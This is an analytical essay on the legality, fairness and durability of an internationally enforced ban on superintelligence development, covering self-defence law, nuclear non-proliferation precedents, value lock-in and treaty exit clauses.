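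The attacks showed how exposed such sites are. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that destroying some of the cooling equipment can shut down a data centre. Kahn notes that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested that new data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. If owners install them, a code will become harder to enforce militarily, even if nobody intends to break it. Foreign governments will also find the defences hard to interpret, because an owner may install anti-aircraft missiles out of fear of a regional war or to protect a forbidden project.

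The strikes also provide an argument for a code. Governments already have reasons to fear attacks on their data centres, so an agreement would not introduce that danger and might reduce it by limiting who may attack what. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, despite fighting a war in 1999. If an AI agreement protected only declared data centres, governments would have a reason to declare them. But a government that distrusted the others might still keep its most important site secret, because anyone who later broke the promise would already have a list of targets.

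## Who has the right to write and enforce the code?

A government that bombs a laboratory to uphold a code needs a legal right to do so. It also needs other governments to accept its judgement about what the code forbids, or they will treat the attack as ordinary aggression.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. After the Second World War, the Charter's drafters took the right to use force away from individual states and gave it to the Security Council (The National, 2026). The two exceptions to the ban are force that the Council authorises and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted.

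The ban on threats is a problem for a code that relies on deterrence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. An enforcer therefore faces the legal problem even if it never carries out the threat.

International law restricts sanctions less than military force. In 1945 the states drafting the UN Charter rejected a Brazilian proposal to ban economic coercion as well as force. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice found that cutting off trade and aid did not violate the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But it also found that the trade embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries, so sanctions can still be illegal when the country imposing them has promised to keep trading.

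The Security Council has much wider powers than any single state. It can act against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack, and in 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat. It could declare superintelligence a threat too and order a country to shut a project down. That would take nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the veto again protects the two most likely violators.

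### Does self-defence cover an unfinished superintelligence?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids the veto by treating attacks on superintelligence projects as self-defence. The people who wrote an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, admitted that they were "not well-versed in international law". No court has ruled on whether states may use force to stop rogue AI, the question that the blog Future of Citizenship took up in October 2026 in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*

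The usual test for striking first comes from the *Caroline* dispute. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard and insisted it had met it.

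Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter permits even this much, since Article 51 mentions only an attack that occurs. *Preventive Attack*, a Slovak study, ties the right of self-defence strictly to an armed attack and distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive force. Governments have mostly made the same distinction. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, although Israel had claimed self-defence.

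More recent practice is less clear. In June 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in collective self-defence with Israel. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued at the time that Israel's own attack was almost certainly illegal, because there was no evidence that Iran had committed itself to using a nuclear weapon it did not yet have.

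A superintelligence project would be even less likely to meet the test. Its developer probably wants money or power and doesn't intend to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for dominance itself as the aggression, but the court held in the Nicaragua case that the only limits on how heavily a state may arm itself are those it has accepted. If gaining military power counted as an armed attack, most large weapons programmes would justify a war.

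The case for relaxing the test is that Webster assumed a defender who waited could still fight. If a finished superintelligence could disable every rival at once, they could defend themselves effectively only before it was finished. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend partly on the scale of the likely harm and on whether the defender would get another chance to act. He was writing about terrorists, but both considerations apply well to superintelligence.

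Suppose, as an invented example, that governments suspect 100 projects, of which 20 are aimed at superintelligence. A year before completion, nobody can tell which 20, but a strike would stop a project nine times in ten. Attacking all 100 would stop 18 of the dangerous projects and hit 80 harmless ones. By the last month, governments have narrowed the list to 25, including all 20 dangerous projects, but the developers have made copies and a strike works only three times in ten. Waiting spares 75 harmless projects but leaves 14 dangerous ones running instead of two. Someone who believes that each of those 14 could kill everyone will find Webster's rule absurd.

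Every government would decide for itself when the relaxed rule applied. China could call an American project a threat to its survival on the same grounds the United States would use against a Chinese one, and each would then have a legal argument for striking first. A United Nations panel considered preventive force in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, and advised governments with good evidence of a distant threat to take the matter to the Security Council. It rejected a right to act alone because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". That is a sound general rule, but the Security Council veto limits its use here.

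Self-defence may be the wrong category, because a machine escaping its developer's control is not an attack by a state. International law also recognises a plea of necessity, for a state that breaks a rule to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker wrecked outside British waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that even a peril far in the future can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

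Extinction by superintelligence does not meet that condition. Scher and colleagues themselves write that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression. Bombing an occupied data centre in another country is much closer to aggression than bombing a wreck.

Covert sabotage raises fewer difficulties. A chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* concludes that poisoning the data a rival uses to train AI would probably not amount to force, so the attacker would not need to plead self-defence. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet did amount to force, though no state has said so. Even without force, sabotage may violate the target's sovereignty. If the target had joined an agreement and broken it, the other members could defend non-violent sabotage as a countermeasure,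 an otherwise illegal act in response to an earlier wrong. They could not use that defence against a country that never joined, because it would have broken no promise to them.

An attacker with a right to use force must still choose lawful targets. A data centre can be a lawful target if its use or purpose contributes effectively to military action, according to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026). A data centre where a company trains a forbidden model for civilian customers would not obviously qualify.

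### Treaties signed under threat

Enforcers might also use threats to make countries join. But Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The standard example is from March 1939, when Hitler's government threatened to bomb Prague and the Czechoslovak president signed his country over to German control.

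Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty only if it was obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force. Iraq accepted disarmament in 1991 after losing a war, but the Security Council had authorised that war, so Iraq could not use Article 52 to void the terms. Economic pressure doesn't void a treaty either. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of developing countries wanted the article to cover such pressure, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning it.

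The self-defence claim can therefore affect whether the AI agreement is valid. Scher and colleagues expect benefits and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in reluctant countries, and neither would invalidate the treaty. But if a country joined because it feared an air strike, its membership would be valid only if the threatened strike was lawful. A later government could argue that the threatened strike was unlawful and declare itself no longer bound by the treaty. It would need evidence, since the International Court of Justice dismissed a vague complaint of this kind from Iceland in 1973.

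Members would also agree in advance not to treat a proper attack on them as aggression. A similar promise turned out badly in Cyprus, where a 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take action with the sole aim of restoring the constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still on the island. The draft's ban on permanent occupation is meant to prevent this, but the Cyprus treaty's limit on the purpose of intervention did not.

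### States that never signed

A treaty creates no duties for a country that has not consented to it. The draft agreement would nevertheless let members attack non-members, including former members. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Members could still attack it afterwards if it worked on superintelligence.

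Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent, because it faced sanctions over its 2006 nuclear test despite having left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member whatever treaties it has signed. The precedent therefore supports enforcement through the Council, but it is little guide to whether a group of states may act alone. The Council also made a general law in 2004, when it ordered all states to stop terrorists from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

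A rule can also become customary international law, binding even states that signed no treaty, once states generally follow it and regard it as law. Such rules usually take years to form, and a state that objects consistently from the start can stay exempt. No customary rule exists for AI training.

Some older duties already apply to every state, including the duty not to knowingly let its territory become the source of serious harm to others. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, thinks this duty and the protection of life are grounds for coordinated action on superintelligence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that human rights law already obliges states to address the threat and to cooperate, and that several human rights tribunals could hear a case about it. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup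 Call*, call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI.

Under these arguments, a reckless government could be in breach of its obligations even if it had signed no agreement, but the breach would not entitle its neighbours to bomb it. The remedy is normally compensation, a court order or a proportionate countermeasure short of force.

### The unequal bargain over nuclear weapons

Legal authority does not make a code fair, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly treats its members unequally. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which also hold the vetoes on the Security Council. Every other member promises never to have nuclear weapons. In return, members may use nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and all members, including the five,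 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has called it nuclear apartheid. It tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology, at American urging, exempted it from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full inspections. Many governments also think that the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

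The best defence of the treaty is that more countries would probably have nuclear weapons without it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. A country such as Sweden or South Korea is safer without a bomb if its neighbours also go without. The treaty's negotiators could hardly have made the five disarm, so insisting on equal terms might have prevented any agreement. Its members also agreed in 1995, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. Some were under heavy American pressure, but most had little wish to leave. The world's arsenals have meanwhile shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

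This defence justifies keeping the treaty as long as the five nuclear states continue to disarm. If the inequality becomes permanent, non-nuclear states will have given up nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise that nobody can enforce.

### Who would decide what breaks an AI code?

The draft agreement on superintelligence is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because its main ban would apply equally to the United States and China. But developers could keep running models they had already trained above the new ceiling, while newcomers could not train their own. The date of the agreement would work somewhat like the nuclear treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, preserving the lead of those who already had the technology.

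The larger inequality is in who makes decisions. Under *Article III* of the earlier version, a conference of all the members would have elected the executive council. Under the later draft, the United States and China would have control and could add other countries. The two could amend the agreement on their own. Everyone else could make recommendations, which the council would not have to adopt, and a country that disliked an amendment could leave only by giving up its chips.

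The definition of an offence could also change, because a technical division would decide which AI research was forbidden and could revise the rules as the field developed. A fixed list would soon be out of date, but this flexibility means that countries would be agreeing to obey rules not yet written. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and a better reflection of where power lies. They also allow lighter inspection of sensitive military sites, and concede that members might see this as unfair.

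### What different cultures agree on

Published AI principles share general terms but differ on the details, which weakens an enforcer's possible defence that it was only upholding values everyone shares. In 2019 the ethicist Anna Jobin and two colleagues compared 84 sets of AI principles and found five ideas in more than half of them: transparency (the most common, in 73), fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed over what each one meant, whom it bound and how to put it into practice. Most of the documents came from rich countries, and almost none came from Africa or South America.

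Ordinary people's judgements show a similar mixture. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Nearly everywhere, they preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer. The preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were online volunteers, many of them young men, so the experiment is a poor guide to any nation's settled values.

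Autonomous weapons are a clear case of agreement in words alone. In 2018 China told United Nations negotiators that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that they killed indiscriminately and could not be switched off once launched. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and continue developing the weapons that worried other countries.

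The first binding international treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, has different limitations. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) links international coordination to safeguarding "common democratic and ethical principles". Most of the governments that negotiated the treaty share those principles, but China's one-party government does not accept the democratic ones. The treaty also lets members exempt activities that protect national security, which are likely to include some of the most dangerous projects.

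Narrow limits meant to prevent disaster are easier to agree on. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and endorsed red lines against AI that copies itself without permission or helps to build weapons of mass destruction. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia, Taiwan and elsewhere backed the call for AI red lines that eWeek reported, but they no longer speak for their governments.

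In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Most governments would agree, but they would disagree about which training run could do it, and an enforcer has to decide that before it uses force. A code has the best claim to represent everyone if it bans a few specific acts, defined in detail, that governments with very different values have each agreed to ban.

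### The cost of selective enforcement

Even a rule that everyone accepts deters less if enforcers favour their friends. In the earlier example, a violation is worth 100 and the penalty is 300, so the chance of punishment must exceed one third to deter violations. If enforcers punish 60 per cent of their rivals' violations and 10 per cent of their friends', and the two groups are equally large, the friends still gain by violating, even though the average chance of punishment is 35 per cent.

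Other states notice when the rules are applied unequally. When the Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, it also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspectors. Israel has never opened its main reactor, at Dimona, to them, and the United Nations has not sanctioned it for refusing. Egypt has cited Israel's position outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a reason not to accept wider inspections. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out new obligations under the treaty until the nuclear powers made more progress on disarmament. Both countries may have other reasons for resisting wider inspections, but the unequal treatment lets them refuse with little damage to their reputations.

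The International Criminal Court lost cooperation in a similar way. Until 2016 all its formal investigations were in Africa. In 2009 the African Union told its members not to help arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, whom the court had charged with war crimes. South Africa let him fly home from a summit in 2015. African governments had asked for several of the investigations, and some leaders who complained of bias were protecting themselves, but the complaint gave them allies they would not otherwise have had.

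The most powerful countries also set an example when they ignore rulings against them. In *China's maritime playbook for AI*, Browne (2026) recalls that China dismissed a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea as a scrap of paper. Thirty years earlier, the United States had vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment. Browne expects China to see limits on powerful AI as containment. An American promise to enforce such limits impartially would be more believable if the United States first accepted inspections and penalties it could not veto.

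## Could enforcement fix one set of values in place?

A lawful and evenly enforced code can still be wrong. In 1713 a peace treaty gave Britain the right to supply enslaved Africans to Spain's American colonies for thirty years, and few European governments thought this shameful. If the great powers of that time had been able to impose their view of slavery everywhere and permanently, people might still be buying slaves. That would have been an example of value lock-in, in which one set of values stays dominant for a very long time and is hard to revise.

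The argument that an enforced global code could cause value lock-in has four steps:

1. An enforced code puts some values into practice and excludes others.
2. Enforcement weakens anyone who lives by different rules, and makes it harder to leave.
3. Without rivals or exits, people have trouble discovering and correcting mistakes.
4. A mistake in the code may therefore last for a very long time.

### Punishment can hold any rule in place

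The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson gave the first two steps some mathematical support in "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992). In their model, members of a group meet repeatedly. In each round they decide whether to help the group at some loss to themselves, and then whether to punish anyone. Punishing harms both the punisher and the person punished. More successful strategies spread.

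As in Axelrod's first game, punishers do worse than people who help but never punish, a problem Henrich and Boyd (2001) also describe. Boyd and Richerson therefore added "moralists", who help, punish people who don't, and punish anyone who fails to punish, which is a version of Axelrod's metanorm. Once moralists are common and the penalties are large enough, nobody gains by behaving differently.

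The same reasoning applies to a harmful rule. Suppose custom requires each of ten farmers to burn part of the harvest. A farmer who burns loses 5, and everyone in the group loses 1 to the smoke from each fire. When all ten obey, each loses 15. A farmer who refuses still loses 9 to the neighbours' smoke, and if each of the nine neighbours imposes a fine of 2, the total loss is 27. Each farmer is therefore better off burning, although all ten would be better off if everyone stopped.

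The model explains how a bad rule can survive once nearly everyone follows it, but not how people come to adopt it. Galan and Izquierdo's results also suggest that such rules may decay when violations become rare. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* presents a more pessimistic model, in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as helpful ones because a norm's evolution depends on how much it burdens the people who follow it.

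Real people will also punish each other into behavior that leaves the group worse off. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, gave groups of four people money that they could keep or pay into a common pot. In one version, the group got back only 80 cents for each dollar paid in, so everyone would have done best to pay nothing. Without punishment, people paid in an average of 0.7 units a round. When they could fine each other, they paid in 3.4, and each person earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment.

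In a second experiment, more than half of the participants judged paying nothing "very inappropriate". Among 30 people who saw records of games with fines, those who saw more punishment tended to condemn non-payers more strongly. Penalties may therefore strengthen the belief that a rule is right. But the games lasted only 20 rounds, and people may have brought the habit of contributing from ordinary life, where it usually helps.

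Punishment has less power to hold people to a rule when they can leave the group. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, added a choice to stay out of the group, like a hunter who goes alone instead of joining a hunting party. Punishers do not punish people who stay out. Fowler found that punishment could then sustain only rules that made members better off than outsiders, so the ten farmers would move away. Suppose contributing lowers a member's payoff by 1, and each member receives 3 when everyone contributes. Each then gains 2, and the group lasts only if going alone yields less than 2.

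This result makes the option to leave especially important for a global code. If the code is enforced only on members, outsiders remain free to show that another rule works better, but enforcing it on everyone removes that check.

### What a world without rivals would lose

Boyd and Richerson thought that competition between groups helps remove bad norms, because people copy or join groups that do better. If one code applied to the whole world, there would be no other group to copy. Bostrom concedes that strong global governance carries this danger. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world authority, political progress could end, because those in charge might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He also counts ideologies and institutional designs among the inventions that could turn out to be black balls, so an institution built to prevent a catastrophe could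 itself be a black ball.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom gives these drawbacks too little attention. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he welcomes the search for new benefits of global governance but wants an equally serious search for new dangers. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", since anyone can answer an extreme story about too little government with an equally extreme story about too much. He had also seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He wrote this in 2018, before AI models could help people attack computer systems, so his last point is weaker now.

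Hanson has argued elsewhere that countries already copy each other's regulations so closely that few places are left to test alternatives. Almost every country, for example, bans paying kidney donors. Iran is the best-known exception, and it provides evidence about a legal market that nobody could have gathered if every country had enforced the same ban.

Uniform values have lasted a long time even without modern technology. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty favoured Confucianism. It was the official philosophy for most of the next two thousand years. But Confucianism changed a great deal in that time, and China's rulers could not stop foreigners from living differently.

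Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of the reasons institutions change. Institutions change because rulers die and their successors want different things, and because officials misunderstand their instructions or stop believing in them. An AI system could keep an exact record of its founders' values, store many copies, and check each copy for errors. Such systems could also replace police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, they argue, it could last for millions of years.

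A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving about 69 years. If AI reduced that yearly chance to one in a million, the period would be about 690,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues assume that people can build AI that reliably does what its makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. They describe what such an institution could do but don't predict that anyone will build one.

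The argument doesn't fit a ban on superintelligence well, because the ban would prevent people from developing the technology most likely to make an institution permanent. Human officials would have to run the ban, and they would age, disagree and retire. They could still use existing AI models to watch people, but keeping one set of values in place for millions of years would probably require them to break the ban themselves.

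### Can a ban stay narrow?

The first step of the argument is weaker for some codes than for others. The ban on blinding lasers commits governments to very little beyond not blinding soldiers. A limit on the size of AI training runs leaves people free to disagree about religion, politics and family life. It does depend on some moral judgements, such as how to weigh safety against the lives that faster medical progress would save. But people with very different values can accept the same limit for different reasons.

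A ban is hard to keep narrow because a technology may change until the original rule no longer covers the danger. Scher and colleagues included a research ban in their draft treaty partly because they think monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable. But to enforce the research ban, the authorities would have to watch scientists as well as machines.

It is unclear how many people that would involve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If a breakthrough let amateurs do the same work, the group could grow to everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, which they estimate at a few million to tens of millions of people. They also expect that the research restrictions might later cover entirely new kinds of AI. They admit that their definition of AI may be too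 broad and needs refining to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

Each extension could be reasonable on its own. A government that accepts inspections of data centres to prevent extinction will find it hard to object to interviews with researchers for the same purpose. The original ban might keep its narrow aim while the powers needed to enforce it became very broad. An official who later wanted to suppress political opponents would find many of those powers useful.

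### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Force can also spread better values. Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease, and the campaign cost roughly 1.8 per cent of national income a year. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

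Naval, legal and diplomatic enforcement cost Britain only about 0.05 per cent of national income. It lost far more by obeying its own rule while its competitors did not. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people shipped across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and others took over that business. The British Empire's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

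The British public kept paying largely because many people thought the slave trade was evil. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes and found that ideology was the main reason members supported the naval patrols. Kaufmann and Pape trace much of the commitment to Protestant Dissenters, who did not belong to the established church and wanted to root out corruption in English society. The Dissenters also held the balance of power between the two main parties at important moments.

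For decades, Britain's campaign against the slave trade seemed to be failing. Traders changed flags to avoid searches, and ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people a decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. France and the United States suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas. Britain had war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape nevertheless credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade.

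*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention (2012)* disputes how much of this success came from force. Brazil had outlawed the slave trade in 1831, but the law had no effect and imports grew. British warships helped end the trade in the 1850s partly because Brazil's government had become strong enough to enforce its own law and its leaders had decided to do so. By one historian's estimate, the naval patrols had stopped only about a tenth of the traffic. Force therefore probably worked best once those using it had allies inside the target country.

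Britain's campaign against the slave trade also grew beyond its original aim. Britain intervened in Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, in 1851 to install a ruler who would cooperate against the trade, then intervened again in 1853 and annexed the territory in 1861. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), the fight against the trade produced a new idea that states could use military force to uphold an agreed humanitarian norm. King Leopold II of Belgium later presented his conquest of the Congo as a fight against slavery, but his agents forced its people to collect rubber.

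The slave-trade campaign is a serious counterexample to the claim that enforcing one moral rule worldwide must entrench a mistake. The norm against slave trading has lasted more than 150 years, and almost nobody wants to weaken it. But Britain could adopt it only because people at home were free to attack the old norm. Dissenters could use newspapers and petitions and contest seats in parliament. Anyone enforcing a code today may be as confident as the British abolitionists were and still be as mistaken as the British government was in 1713, so a code is safer if people can argue against it even when they are forbidden to break it.

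### Could competition lock values in too?

Values could also become fixed if every country were free to develop dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, because it would centralise AI equipment and track researchers, but they think the present race is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They could then impose their values on everyone else and prevent any rival from arising.

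Competition could also produce values nobody chose. If countries that ignored privacy or workers' rights developed AI faster, others might copy them to keep up. If a race to develop AI ended in human extinction, later correction would be impossible.

This reply compares two dangers, so it doesn't show that the treaty is safe. How persuasive it is depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon and give its owners decisive power. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually among many companies and countries has less reason to accept a powerful authority now. Scher and colleagues add that governments could limit abuse through transparency, shared control and narrowly defined powers. These safeguards are sensible, but a government that wanted to abuse its power would try to remove them first.

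MacAskill wants a world that can keep exploring different moral ideas, but thinks people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from locking in everything else, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Germany's constitution, which protects human dignity and democracy from amendment, is a modest precedent. On these grounds, a code that forbade anyone to seize permanent control of the world would be easier to defend than one that settled how people should live.

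### Matthew Barnett's warning about an endless pause

A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*), argued this in a September 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He observed that some bans on new technology end quickly, like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, while others become lasting law. For example, a pause on nuclear testing that began in 1958 led to the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

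Barnett argued that computers would keep getting cheaper, so a lasting ban on training powerful AI models would need ever wider controls. Eventually, governments might have to create something close to a world government to enforce it on every country and company. People would lose the benefits of AI, and that authority might be hard to dismantle. He thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, and would be much worse than a brief one.

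His historical examples support the argument only weakly. The nuclear test pause collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Governments had to negotiate the later treaty separately, and it did not require a world government. AI is also far more profitable than nuclear tests, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to end a ban, perhaps too early.

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would reduce the need for ever wider controls. They say a five-year halt might substantially reduce the danger but still not be enough, so governments should prepare for one lasting decades and end it sooner if they can. Supporters of a pause often argue that governments can lift a ban later but can't undo extinction. This is a good reason to accept some risk of waiting too long. But if a ban created an authority that nobody could remove, that mistake might also be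 irreversible.

Barnett's warning is most convincing when applied to the powers that enforcement creates. A government could lift a ban on AI research but keep the surveillance system built to police the ban. An agreement would therefore need rules for ending the surveillance as well as the ban.

### How hard would the draft treaty be to change?

The draft by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely. They regard the need for consensus on the Executive Council as a strength because it would protect the ban from short-term pressure to weaken it. But it would also let either the United States or China keep the whole ban in force after everyone else wanted to end it.

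Small changes could happen faster. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the computing limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, which is a useful check on emergency powers. But the emergency rule would mostly be used to tighten restrictions, since relaxing them is seldom urgent.

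The Council would also hold a conference every three years to review how the treaty was working. All members could attend, but they could not force a change. The head of the technical body would be in no position to challenge the Council either, because the Council would appoint that person and could dismiss them.

Adding countries to the Council would make it more representative but, if every member must agree to a reform, harder to correct. Suppose each member has an even chance of supporting a reform, independently of the others. Two members would both support it a quarter of the time, while five would all support it only about 3 per cent of the time. The treaty would need a different voting rule to become fairer without also becoming more rigid.

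Under the draft, a country could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, but members could still attack it for working on superintelligence. In Fowler's model, punishers leave outsiders alone, which lets outsiders keep a harmful rule in check. The draft deliberately removes that protection.

Former members could still run their societies as they liked in every other respect, so the ban would be far from a general lock-in of values. They could also publish evidence that the ban was mistaken, but they could not test that claim by building the forbidden system. Forbidding such a test may be the right choice for a technology that might kill everyone, but members would have to find out whether superintelligence was safe without anyone building it.

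The United States and China would be much less constrained, because a threat to attack a nuclear power is hard to believe. The rules would therefore bind smaller countries most.

### Expiry dates and exit conditions

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a ban on AI development could end. Most proposals cover restrictions in far more detail than when to lift them. None of the major arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. A treaty with no exit clause can also be harder to leave, because under the Vienna Convention a country normally can't withdraw from one unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

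Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by how accurately they track whether the danger has fallen and how easily everyone can verify that they have been met.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events justify withdrawal | Low | Low | High | Medium |
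| AI causes few incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparations succeed | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition is also hard to define. A panel of experts might certify that AI was safe enough, but governments could disagree with it about which risks mattered most. Companies would have a financial reason to make their systems look safe. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful content, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

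Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose. If the agreement could end only once a particular country had joined a joint AI project, that country could keep the agreement in force by refusing to join.

Scher and colleagues suggest combining several conditions for lifting the ban, including years of success in solving safety problems, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. Each added condition makes an unsafe release less likely, but also gives opponents of AI another reason to keep the ban. Unemployment, for example, could last for decades for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

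Finke recommends that an agreement run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period is short because Finke assumes that some country outside the agreement might start to catch up. Without that risk, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

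An expiry date matters mainly because it changes what happens when governments disagree. Suppose the United States and China each have a 20 per cent chance of wanting to end the ban at a given review, independently of each other. A treaty with no expiry date that can be changed only by consensus would end only if both wanted to end it, so it would have a 4 per cent chance of ending. A treaty that expired unless both countries renewed it would have a 36 per cent chance. Over three reviews, the chance of ending would rise to about 12 per cent for the first treaty and 74 per cent for the second.

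The treaty with an expiry date would be much riskier if superintelligence were still dangerous, while the unlimited treaty would be more likely to keep a harmful ban in place if the danger had passed. Finke also notes that developers could use the last years before expiry to prepare for a rapid expansion, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. When the Washington Naval Treaty's limits ended in 1936, for example, two years after Japan gave notice, the major navies began building freely again.

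An expiry date doesn't always keep a treaty from becoming permanent either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, but its members made it permanent in 1995. After that, the nuclear powers no longer had to worry that other countries would refuse to renew it if disarmament was too slow.

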